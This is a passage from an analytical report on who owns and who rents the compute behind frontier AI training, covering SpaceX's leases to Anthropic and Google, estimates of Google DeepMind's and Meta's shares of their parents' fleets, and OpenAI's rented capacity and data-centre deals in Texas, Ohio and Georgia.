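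SpaceX disclosed the price later in May, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk called it a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period and said the short term was SpaceX's idea. Under those terms, either company could have left by early November.

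Neither company left, and the deal grew. Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, sets a ceiling of $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The deal now has two sets of terms. The companies can't cancel the first until January 2027 or the second until March, after which the 90-day notice applies again. Infobae calculates that the agreements could end from late April and late June 2027, while Cape Fear Advisors arrive at early April and the end of May. The estimates differ only because they assume different days in January and March for the earliest notice.

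SpaceX's third-quarter results give a rough idea of how far the expansion had gone by the autumn. In its filing, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Revenue for the quarter was $14.58 billion, so Customer B paid about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month. If Customer B is Anthropic, it was already paying a third more than the rate in SpaceX's prospectus.

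It is unclear whether the arrangement will outlast the first exit dates. According to a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts that circulated on X on 11 November, the SpaceX contract would end by mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. As of 17 November, Infobae knew of no cancellation notice.

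Google also became a tenant, despite the size of its own fleet. Its deal covers 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, pays $150 million a month. By October, SpaceX's AI income came mainly from renting out data-centre capacity rather than from its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

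### How much SpaceXAI has left

The answer depends on the size of Colossus 2, for which Epoch AI has published two figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e as of mid-June. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed 946 megawatts on 6 November, and its public revision log shows no change to the site between 19 October and that date. By the end of November, Epoch AI's dataset gave 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e. This is the current figure, and it makes Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks.

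SpaceX's figures are closer to the larger estimate. The company reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Colossus 1 draws up to about 340 megawatts, so the two sites together would total 1.29 gigawatts using Epoch AI's older figure and 1.59 using its newer one. SpaceX may measure power differently, but some of the growth probably happened before Epoch AI recorded it.

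With both sites, SpaceX has about 1.75 million H100e. How much of this its tenants use is not public, but it can be guessed from the prices. Google pays roughly $3,300 a month per H100e. At that price, Anthropic's original $1.25 billion would have paid for about 380,000 H100e, which is all of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 more, so the price seems about right. At the same price, $3.1 billion would pay for about 940,000 H100e. Adding Google's share and about 46,000 for Reflection gives 1.27 million, or 72% of what SpaceX had at the end of November.

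That would leave SpaceXAI with under half a million H100e, less than it had a year before. The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium, which would mean it gets fewer chips for its money. Colossus 2 should also reach 1.82 million H100e early in 2027. But SpaceXAI may already rent out more of its machines than it uses, although in 2025 it looked like the best example of a developer training on its own.

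Leasing Colossus 1 had a much smaller effect on the aggregate share, adding 1.7 percentage points (276,000 of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025). The lease may not have changed the frontier share at all. Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, wrote in May that the Colossus capacity was for inference. None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to use it that way. If Anthropic trained a frontier model there, the frontier share would rise even though no chips had been added or moved.

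A change of user can also introduce errors into the historical record. Epoch AI's table of data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row, including those for 2024 and 2025, when only xAI used the site. Anyone who used the table to look up the user of Grok 3's training site would wrongly conclude that xAI had trained the model on a machine rented to someone else. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, changed from an outside user to an in-house one. It began using Colossus as a partner, and SpaceX then bought it.

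## Google and Meta: large fleets with many uses besides frontier training

At the end of 2025, Google owned about nine times as much AI compute as xAI, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably had only about two and a half times as much as xAI to work with. Meta owned four times as much as xAI, and its lab had perhaps one and a half times as much as xAI. xAI bought its chips mainly to develop Grok, whereas Google and Meta also run their other products on theirs, and Google rents many out. The number of chips a parent company owns is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier training it does. Neither Google nor Meta publishes a full breakdown of these uses, and the best public estimates, from Epoch AI, depend on several guesses.

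### From Google's fleet to DeepMind's part of it

Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's compute whatever the laboratory uses for research and training, plus the chips that run its Gemini models for users. The estimate starts from the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, which were 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia GPUs. Some of these were still waiting for installation, so Epoch AI multiplies the total by 0.69, which leaves 3.42 million in operation. To the 35% of Google Cloud's half that already figured in the estimate of the aggregate share, Epoch AI adds a guess of 57% of the internal half. DeepMind's fraction of the whole is then

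0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million H100e. The 90% interval runs from 1.01 million to 2.55 million. The same median values imply the following division of the whole fleet.

| Use of Google's working chips, end of 2025 | Share | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and training, and Gemini in consumer products | 28.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemini for business customers of Google Cloud | 17.5% | 0.60 |
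| Cloud customers' rentals, and other companies' models on Google Cloud | 32.5% | 1.11 |
| Google's remaining uses, such as advertising and maps | 21.5% | 0.74 |

Three of the inputs contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the estimate for DeepMind. Varying only the share of chips in operation across Epoch AI's interval of 55% to 88% gives 1.26 million to 2.02 million. Varying only DeepMind's share of the internal half from 40% to 81% gives 1.28 million to 1.98 million, and varying only its share of the cloud half from 20% to 61% gives 1.32 million to 2.02 million.

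Of these inputs, Google has disclosed only the split between Google Cloud and everything else. In March 2026 its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that half or slightly more of the year's machine-learning compute would go to the cloud business, according to a transcript from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026). Google hasn't said whether it measures the split in electrical power, dollars or computing speed. The split hardly affects the result, since DeepMind would have 1.61 million H100e if the cloud's share were 45% and 1.54 million if it were 55%.

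### The evidence for DeepMind's share

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the cloud half by comparing Google with its rivals. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers, so Google presumably used less than that to run Gemini for businesses. The cloud half of Google's working fleet was between 1.6 million and 2 million H100e, so DeepMind's share of it is unlikely to be above one half. The argument is sensible but gives only an upper limit, and the 35% estimate is a guess somewhere below it.

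Google's figures for Gemini usage don't narrow this down, because usage could have grown very quickly without taking any more of Google's chips. According to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), customers who connect directly to Google's models were using more than 10 billion tokens a minute by the end of 2025, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. Google also said on the call that it had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% per unit over the year. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it fell by about 32% in the last quarter, so serving 43% more tokens would have cost about 2% less.

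For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at Alphabet's $16.76 billion expense for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. This mostly paid for shared AI research but also included legal costs and philanthropy. Google's own TPUs cost it much less than Nvidia chips cost a cloud customer, probably under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.76 billion bought compute at that price, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for R&D alone. Epoch AI thinks this is perhaps too high, partly because nobody outside Google knows how much of the money went to salaries and data.

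SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's share higher still, estimating that its training uses about 40% of all Google's compute. If Google Cloud takes half of the total, that would leave about 10% for the consumer version of Gemini, the AI summaries in Google Search, YouTube's recommendations and the advertising business, which earns about as much as Meta's. That seems too little, so either the 40% is too high or SemiAnalysis and Google are measuring different things.

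Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is weaker. It puts DeepMind at 420,000 H100e at the end of that year, with an interval from 214,000 to 775,000. Google had not disclosed a split between cloud and internal use for 2024, so Epoch AI extended its 2025 range backwards and widened it, calling the result "a fairly unprincipled guess". The medians imply that DeepMind's compute nearly quadrupled in 2025, but that growth rate is too uncertain to carry much weight.

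Even a perfect figure for DeepMind's compute would not measure its frontier training, because it would also include serving Gemini's users, work on image and video models, and basic research. If DeepMind used 7% of its compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would occupy an average of about 110,000 H100e, or just over 2% of the chips Google owned. At the utilisation assumed earlier, that many chips would complete a run of Grok 4's estimated size in about seven months. There is no evidence that DeepMind's percentage matches OpenAI's, but it would have to be many times higher for Google's chip count to be a useful guide to DeepMind's frontier training.

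### One fleet, rented and in-house

Google trains Gemini on its TPUs and also rents them to Gemini's competitors. Epoch AI's *FAQ* presumes that laboratories inside larger companies mostly use their parents' chips, and Ashkenazi said that Alphabet predominantly uses TPUs for its own work. Google also told investors that its cloud accelerators serve the leading frontier laboratories. Anthropic, for example, rents large numbers of TPUs. If Anthropic trains a frontier model on them, that run counts as rented, while a Gemini run on identical chips counts as in-house. A list of Google's chips by type and location would not show which were used for rented runs and which for in-house ones.

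Google can also change how it divides its chips between its own work and cloud customers. Ashkenazi said that the company shifts TPU capacity to wherever it is needed, reviews its allocations very frequently and may reassign compute when demand changes. She also said that Google had ended several quarters in a row with more demand for its cloud services than it could supply. Google could therefore often have rented out the chips it gives to DeepMind. Long contracts with cloud customers presumably limit how fast it can take chips back.

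If Google moved a tenth of its working fleet from advertising to cloud rentals, the aggregate share would rise by about two percentage points and the frontier share would not change. If it used those chips for a new Gemini run instead, the frontier share would fall and the aggregate share would not change. The total number of chips Google owns would stay the same in both cases.

Google's cloud revenue rose 82% in the second quarter of 2026, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to demand for AI infrastructure and AI services. Its backlog of signed contracts was $514 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026*, up from $240 billion at the end of 2025. These figures don't show that Google is renting out a larger fraction of its chips, because revenue includes sales of Gemini and ordinary software, and the backlog covers capacity that Google has yet to build.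 Ashkenazi forecast nearly the same split for 2026 as in 2025, so the rented part has probably grown roughly in line with the rest.

The revenue also includes sales of whole TPU systems, which never enter Google's rental fleet. Any Gemini training run on the capacity Google rents from SpaceX would count as rented.

### Meta's feeds, advertisements and frontier laboratory

At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but it had to split that compute between Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which develops its frontier models, and the recommendation systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements appear on Facebook and Instagram. Meta trains some of these systems on thousands of GPUs.

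Epoch AI estimates MSL's compute much as it does DeepMind's. It starts with 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 458,000 of AMD chips, and assumes 74% of them were running, which gives 1.72 million H100e. It assigns 52% of these, or 892,000, to MSL. It then adds about 91,000 for capacity that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies by the end of the year. The median of the simulated totals is 996,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 606,000 to 1.64 million.

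The 52% matters most, and its interval runs from 33% to 81%. Epoch AI based it partly on a mid-2025 podcast in which industry analysts remarked offhand that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute that Meta added during 2025 to MSL. Adding half of that year's growth to Epoch AI's estimate of 248,000 H100e for the end of 2024 gives about 830,000. This is close to the 892,000, but the two figures aren't independent, because SemiAnalysis's view influenced Epoch AI's percentage.

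Meta's financial disclosures reveal little about how it splits AI hardware between recommendation systems and generative AI. Early in 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business and not to generative AI. But the core business also needs things unrelated to AI, such as offices and ordinary servers. In an example from Epoch AI, AI takes 70% of the spending and the core business takes 51%. If the 30% that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, recommendation systems take only the remaining 21%, which is 30% of the AI spending. Meta's statement could then be true even if MSL had most of the new AI hardware.

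Meta has good commercial reasons to keep a large share of its compute for recommendations. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the core business could profitably use much more compute than Meta had been able to give it (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*). A year later Meta credited its advertising models and AI analysis of users with an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook advertisements, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. The same article describes an Instagram trial that used large language models to analyse users' preferences, with the aim of improving advertising. If Meta does more of this, the laboratory and the advertising business will use the same kind of model, and dividing the chips between them will be even harder.

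It isn't clear what Meta does with its AMD chips, which make up about a fifth of its compute. Epoch AI assumes that MSL uses 52% of them, the same share as for the Nvidia chips. If Meta instead used all the AMD chips for recommendations and MSL used 52% of the Nvidia chips, the lab's part of the owned fleet would fall to about 710,000 H100e.

### From Llama 3 to Prometheus

Meta has used only a small part of its fleet for the training runs it has described. It trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, with about twice the FLOP used to train GPT-4. This was one of the largest known runs at the time, though still below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e by the end of 2024, and 16,000 H100s would be about 2% of that. The fleet was smaller when Meta trained the model, so the true share was somewhat higher.

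Meta had also announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and in late 2024 it built one of 100,000, which it said would train frontier models. The 100,000-chip cluster was 12% of the 829,000, or about 15% of a lower total that Epoch AI uses elsewhere. But a frontier run may use only part of such a cluster. The largest run that Meta disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained on 32,000 H100s and never released. If Meta did this on the 100,000-chip cluster, about two-thirds of the chips were available for other jobs.

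Meta then rebuilt its AI programme, hiring heavily and paying $15 billion in a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI. The first model under Wang, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Meta launched Muse and Muse Wonder in the third quarter, and Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder its "first frontier model". That label implies that no version of Llama was a frontier model, but Epoch AI describes Llama 3 405B as frontier-scale. Meta's first frontier run was therefore in 2024 by Epoch AI's description, or about two years later by Meta's.

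Meta trained the Muse models in-house, at a data centre in New Albany, Ohio, that had handled ordinary web traffic two years earlier. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster there, which Meta calls Prometheus. It has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about 1 million. If all 1 million were Nvidia GB200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, Prometheus alone would have more computing power than the whole fleet Meta owned at the end of 2025. Meta hasn't said how many of the GPUs it used for the Muse Wonder run.

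Lee and colleagues also show why a company can't simply use its spare chips for a frontier run. A fault in one machine can slow or stop an entire training job. Meta's systems averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the Muse Wonder runs, which would mean one interruption roughly every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Meta still kept its pre-training runs doing useful work more than 85% of the time. That takes a fast network between the chips and a lot of engineering at one site, so idle GPUs scattered across Meta's other data centres would not easily substitute.

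### Meta as a tenant, and perhaps a landlord

Although Meta already owned so much compute, it signed several large rental deals in 2025, reportedly including $14.2 billion with CoreWeave until the end of 2031, $10 billion with Google over six years, and $3 billion with the neocloud Nebius over five years. Reports also described a $20 billion deal with Oracle, but neither company had officially confirmed it and its length was unknown. If the Oracle deal lasts six years, the four together cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Meta disclosed $40 billion of cloud contracts signed in October 2025 alone, but these probably include some of the same deals.

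Little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's chief executive said Meta's capacity would start in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, only CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of its $2 billion in revenue, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at an annual rate of at most $800 million, about a third of the full rate. Epoch AI estimates a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was active at the end of 2025.

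The deals could matter much more once they reach full size. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, $7 billion to $8 billion a year would pay for about 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, roughly two-thirds of MSL's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Meta signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026. Epoch AI assigns all the rented capacity to MSL to keep the model simple, but Meta could use it for recommendations and free its own chips for MSL. Meta's next frontier training run will count as rented only if it runs on rented capacity, however large Meta's own fleet is.

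Meta may also start renting out its own chips. On 1 July 2026, The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the company was forming a business to sell its excess capacity. Meta was considering hosting AI models, including its own, and charging developers to use them, or selling "raw" computing capacity as CoreWeave does. The aggregate share leaves out sales of a model's answers, so only raw capacity would clearly add to it. Zuckerberg had told shareholders in May that selling capacity was "definitely on the table".

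The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* compares the plan with SpaceX's rentals and suggests that building better models wasn't enough of a reason for Meta to keep all its chips. Hoffman sees the plan more as a response to impatient investors, who had rewarded Alphabet and Amazon for turning similar spending into cloud revenue. In October, Zuckerberg said that expanding the Muse agent from the United States and Canada to the rest of the world would take time because it needed so much compute, which is some evidence against a large surplus.

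Meta does not seem to have launched the cloud business by November 2026. That month it chose Dave Brown as its next head of infrastructure. Brown had spent nearly two decades at Amazon Web Services, most recently running its computing and machine-learning services, according to News India Times' *Meta's Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). That experience would suit a company planning to sell compute, but it would be just as useful to one spending $135 billion to $145 billion in a year, mostly on infrastructure for its own use.

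Epoch AI expects outside investors to own part of Hyperion, another very large site that Meta is building. If they own only buildings and power equipment, Meta still owns the chips and a training run there is in-house. If they also own chips and lease them to Meta, the run could count as in-house or rented, as with xAI's leased chips, and a single large run could greatly change the share of frontier training on rented capacity.

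### The effect on the aggregate and frontier shares

Meta owned 11.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and rented out none of it. In the middle case worked out earlier, about 45% of the world's AI compute was in rented clouds. Excluding Meta's chips from the total would raise that share to about 50%. Google's fleet lowers the share by nearly as much, even though Google is a major cloud company, because it rents out only about a third of its chips.

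Meta has done very few training runs that could affect the share of frontier runs on rented chips. Llama 4 Behemoth doesn't count if a frontier run has to produce a released model, and Llama 3 405B doesn't count if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Muse Wonder is the clearest case so far. But developers do so few frontier runs that one more can change the share a lot. If four of five frontier runs in a year were on rented chips, a sixth on Meta's own chips would lower the share from 80% to 67%.

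Google's compute and the frontier training runs on it are both split between rented and in-house. About 1.1 million H100e of its working chips, or 7% of the world's, served tenants or ran other companies' models, and Google used the remaining 2.3 million for its own work. Its Gemini runs count as in-house, and its tenants' frontier runs count as rented.

Google DeepMind and MSL make up a larger share of the frontier if it includes all the compute of the five leading developers. By Epoch AI's median estimates, they have 2.6 million of the 6.1 million H100e, or 42%, and almost all of their compute is in-house. With the other three developers at their medians, their share would be 31% if both laboratories were at the low end of their intervals and 54% if both were at the high end.

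## OpenAI: frontier training on rented capacity

OpenAI probably had about as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, or slightly more, but it owned very little of the hardware. Other companies almost certainly owned the chips that trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so both runs count as rented. It is much harder to find out how large such runs are, or how much of OpenAI's compute they use.

### From gigawatts to chips

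Of the five largest frontier developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total compute over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into H100e by estimating which chips that much power would have run.

A data centre's power can mean the peak draw of its computing equipment or the draw of the whole site, including cooling. The whole site draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI gives 90% weight to the narrower meaning because technology companies usually quote power that way, and because the wider meaning would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own count, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment.

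Epoch AI next guesses the mix of chips. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia hardware on multiyear contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that chips stay in the fleet once they arrive. It also assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the peak speed.

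A fleet of 1,950 megawatts would therefore amount to 1.34 million H100e if it were all H100s and 2.36 million if it were all GB200s. Epoch AI's median for the actual mix is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The installation delay matters because Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips only around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means OpenAI had fewer of them a year later.

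Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's total includes months when the fleet was smaller, so Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year and divided it by the price of a chip-hour. This gave 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power-based estimate. If spending grew at a steady rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025, which would mean OpenAI was paying about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

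The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly. Neither method involves counting chips, but the close match for 2025 makes a large error in that year's figure less likely.

The total probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. That makes sense for a question about training, because OpenAI probably can't reassign those chips to research.

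### Who owns the machines

As of 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In its annual report, Nvidia says an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

OpenAI has been adding compute suppliers. It signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to provide 457 megawatts of dedicated AMD chips for six years, with the first available in the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. The new cloud agreements helped raise OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 from about $600 billion earlier in the year to about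 $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*.

Some of this capacity is for inference rather than training. OpenAI has a $10 billion deal with the chip maker Cerebras for 750 megawatts through 2028, meant for inference that needs fast responses. Those 750 megawatts equal about 40% of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

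### How little of it goes to final runs

If the roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025 still applied at the end of that year, about 870,000 H100e were used for R&D. Most of that probably went to experiments, as in 2024. If final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for 2024, they used about 84,000 H100e, or 5% of the fleet. At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about nine months on that many chips.

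The actual percentage for 2025 is not public, but it may have fallen, because OpenAI's capacity tripled that year while GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. An estimate based on the size of OpenAI's fleet would have predicted a larger run.

The fleet also doesn't tightly limit the size of a run. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. OpenAI could have used that much compute for one enormous run, dozens of smaller ones, or thousands of experiments, and the gigawatt figures would be the same.

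Knowing that OpenAI rents its training capacity is enough for a simple count of frontier runs. Weighting that count by FLOP also requires the size of each run, which outsiders don't know for OpenAI's newest models.

### Why OpenAI didn't build its own

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, envisioned a joint venture with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank that would invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. OpenAI's employees then looked for land for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI.

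The plan failed because OpenAI would have had to pay a significant premium to raise the money itself. Lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease, because the rent repays the loan.

A few percentage points of interest matter on projects this large. Suppose a $10 billion data centre is financed with a loan repaid in equal instalments over 15 years. At 6% interest the payments are about $1.03 billion a year, and at 9% they are $1.24 billion, or 20% more. These rates are illustrative because the terms lenders offered OpenAI are not public. A landlord that can borrow at the lower rate could earn a fair margin and still charge OpenAI less than it would pay to own the building.

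OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American sites, more than twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. The two companies reportedly share the risk of cost overruns and the benefit of any savings. OpenAI therefore carries some of an owner's risks without owning the machines, unlike an ordinary cloud customer, which leaves construction costs to the provider.

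OpenAI also rents Oracle's chips at Stargate's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas. By July 2026 it had decided not to expand that campus and had scaled back projects in Britain and Norway, according to 金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026). None of these changes moved OpenAI's training onto its own chips. Stargate's partners now vary by site.

### Milam County: the landlord owns it, the tenant designs it

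OpenAI had hoped that a site in Milam County, Texas, would be the first data centre it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's staff travelled to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, and the companies announced a compromise in January 2026. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, would build and operate the 1.2-gigawatt site, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, OpenAI's lawyers on the deal. OpenAI and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy.

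The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation has registered a building there with four data halls. It lists Milam County Data Center LLC as the owner and OpenAI as the tenant, and says OpenAI is not providing the private funds. But OpenAI controls the design, including the power and cooling systems, the rack layout and the cluster architecture. Tom's Hardware explains that this lets OpenAI decide how to group the chips, how many form a single training unit and how to connect them. These choices largely determine how large a training run the site can support.

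A tenant can therefore have more say over a training cluster than the company that owns the site. OpenAI may also gain some influence as a shareholder, because it expects to own a single-digit percentage of SB Energy after the developer goes public. It also holds warrants, or rights to buy more shares on set terms, that were worth an estimated $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. SB Energy warned investors in its draft listing documents that it depends heavily on OpenAI.

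One party owns the site and another decides what it can do, but whether a training run there is rented or in-house depends on who owns the chips.

### Ohio: a leased building that may hold OpenAI's own chips

OpenAI's largest lease is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, announced on 17 August 2026. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). The campus will have a 10-gigawatt power supply and room for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than four times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. In June, while the deal was still being negotiated, Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described it as completing OpenAI's shift from building to renting.

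Nvidia's guarantee addresses the borrowing problem that had stopped OpenAI's earlier plans. If OpenAI left, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell the site. Nvidia would make up any shortfall in the sale value, up to $105 billion for the first phase, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Lenders can be more confident of being repaid even if OpenAI fails. In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase.

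Accounts of the guarantee differ. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times carried, said Nvidia was backing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes support for defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as for the site's value.

The lease covers the land, the power and the shell of the building, but not the chips. Nvidia has discussed lending OpenAI the money to buy them. The loans could reach $350 billion over the life of the project, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. If OpenAI bought the chips, a frontier run in Ohio would count as in-house even though SB Energy owned the building. Press reports that call the site "leased" could then lead readers to overestimate how much of OpenAI's training is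 on rented capacity.

The campus won't affect any count of training runs soon. SB Energy had no data centres in operation in August 2026. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a newsletter article based on the companies' filings, reports that SB Energy filed the signed guarantee for the first Ohio building on 19 November. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in its financial year that begins on 31 January 2028.

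### Georgia and the autumn's changes in management

OpenAI also wants sites of its own. In July 2026 it announced Project Camellia, a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, which it says it is designing and developing. It has bought the land and contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI was still choosing a partner to build and operate the site, but Sachin Katti, who then led its compute strategy, said OpenAI might run part of it itself. Although OpenAI owns the land, it isn't clear from that who will own the chips.

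The project also faces local opposition. County commissioners postponed their decision on final approval from 4 to 19 November, and residents have filed three lawsuits, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI обвинили в «гражданском рэкете» в связи с ЦОД Project Camellia*. ServerNews gives 2028 as the earliest date for construction, the year OpenAI had planned to open the first part of the campus. After voters in the November midterm elections backed dozens of local restrictions on data centres, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that some of the company's projects might be delayed, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*.

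| Site | Owner of the site | Owner of the chips | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cloud sites, including Abilene | Cloud companies or their landlords | Cloud companies | In use |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Unclear | Not operating in August 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Possibly OpenAI | First building due in 2028 or later |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI has bought the land | Unclear | Awaiting county approval in November 2026 |

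Uday Ruddarraju took over Katti's role in charge of these projects in October and now runs both compute and infrastructure, while Katti stays on as an adviser, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*. Ruddarraju came from xAI, where he worked on the training run for Grok 3. OpenAI's data-centre chief, Chris Malone, had already left by August, and Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in Stargate, had gone to Meta.

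Two former xAI managers now hold senior infrastructure jobs at OpenAI. One of them, Brent Mayo, helped to build Colossus, and his main task at OpenAI is to make sure that its cloud partners finish their data centres on time. OpenAI would need someone in that job even if it rented all its chips, so his hiring is not strong evidence that it wants to run its own clusters as xAI does.

OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, almost entirely on other companies' machines. This record so far does not fit the common claim that frontier firms increasingly own their clusters. In November 2026 OpenAI made promises to local communities about "the campuses we own and operate", as quoted in Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*. That phrase may one day describe the Georgia campus, but neither it nor the Ohio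 campus is likely to hold a training run before 2028. Unless OpenAI buys chips for Milam County or for someone else's building before then, its frontier runs in 2026 and 2027 will all count as rented.

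## Anthropic: whole campuses built for one tenant

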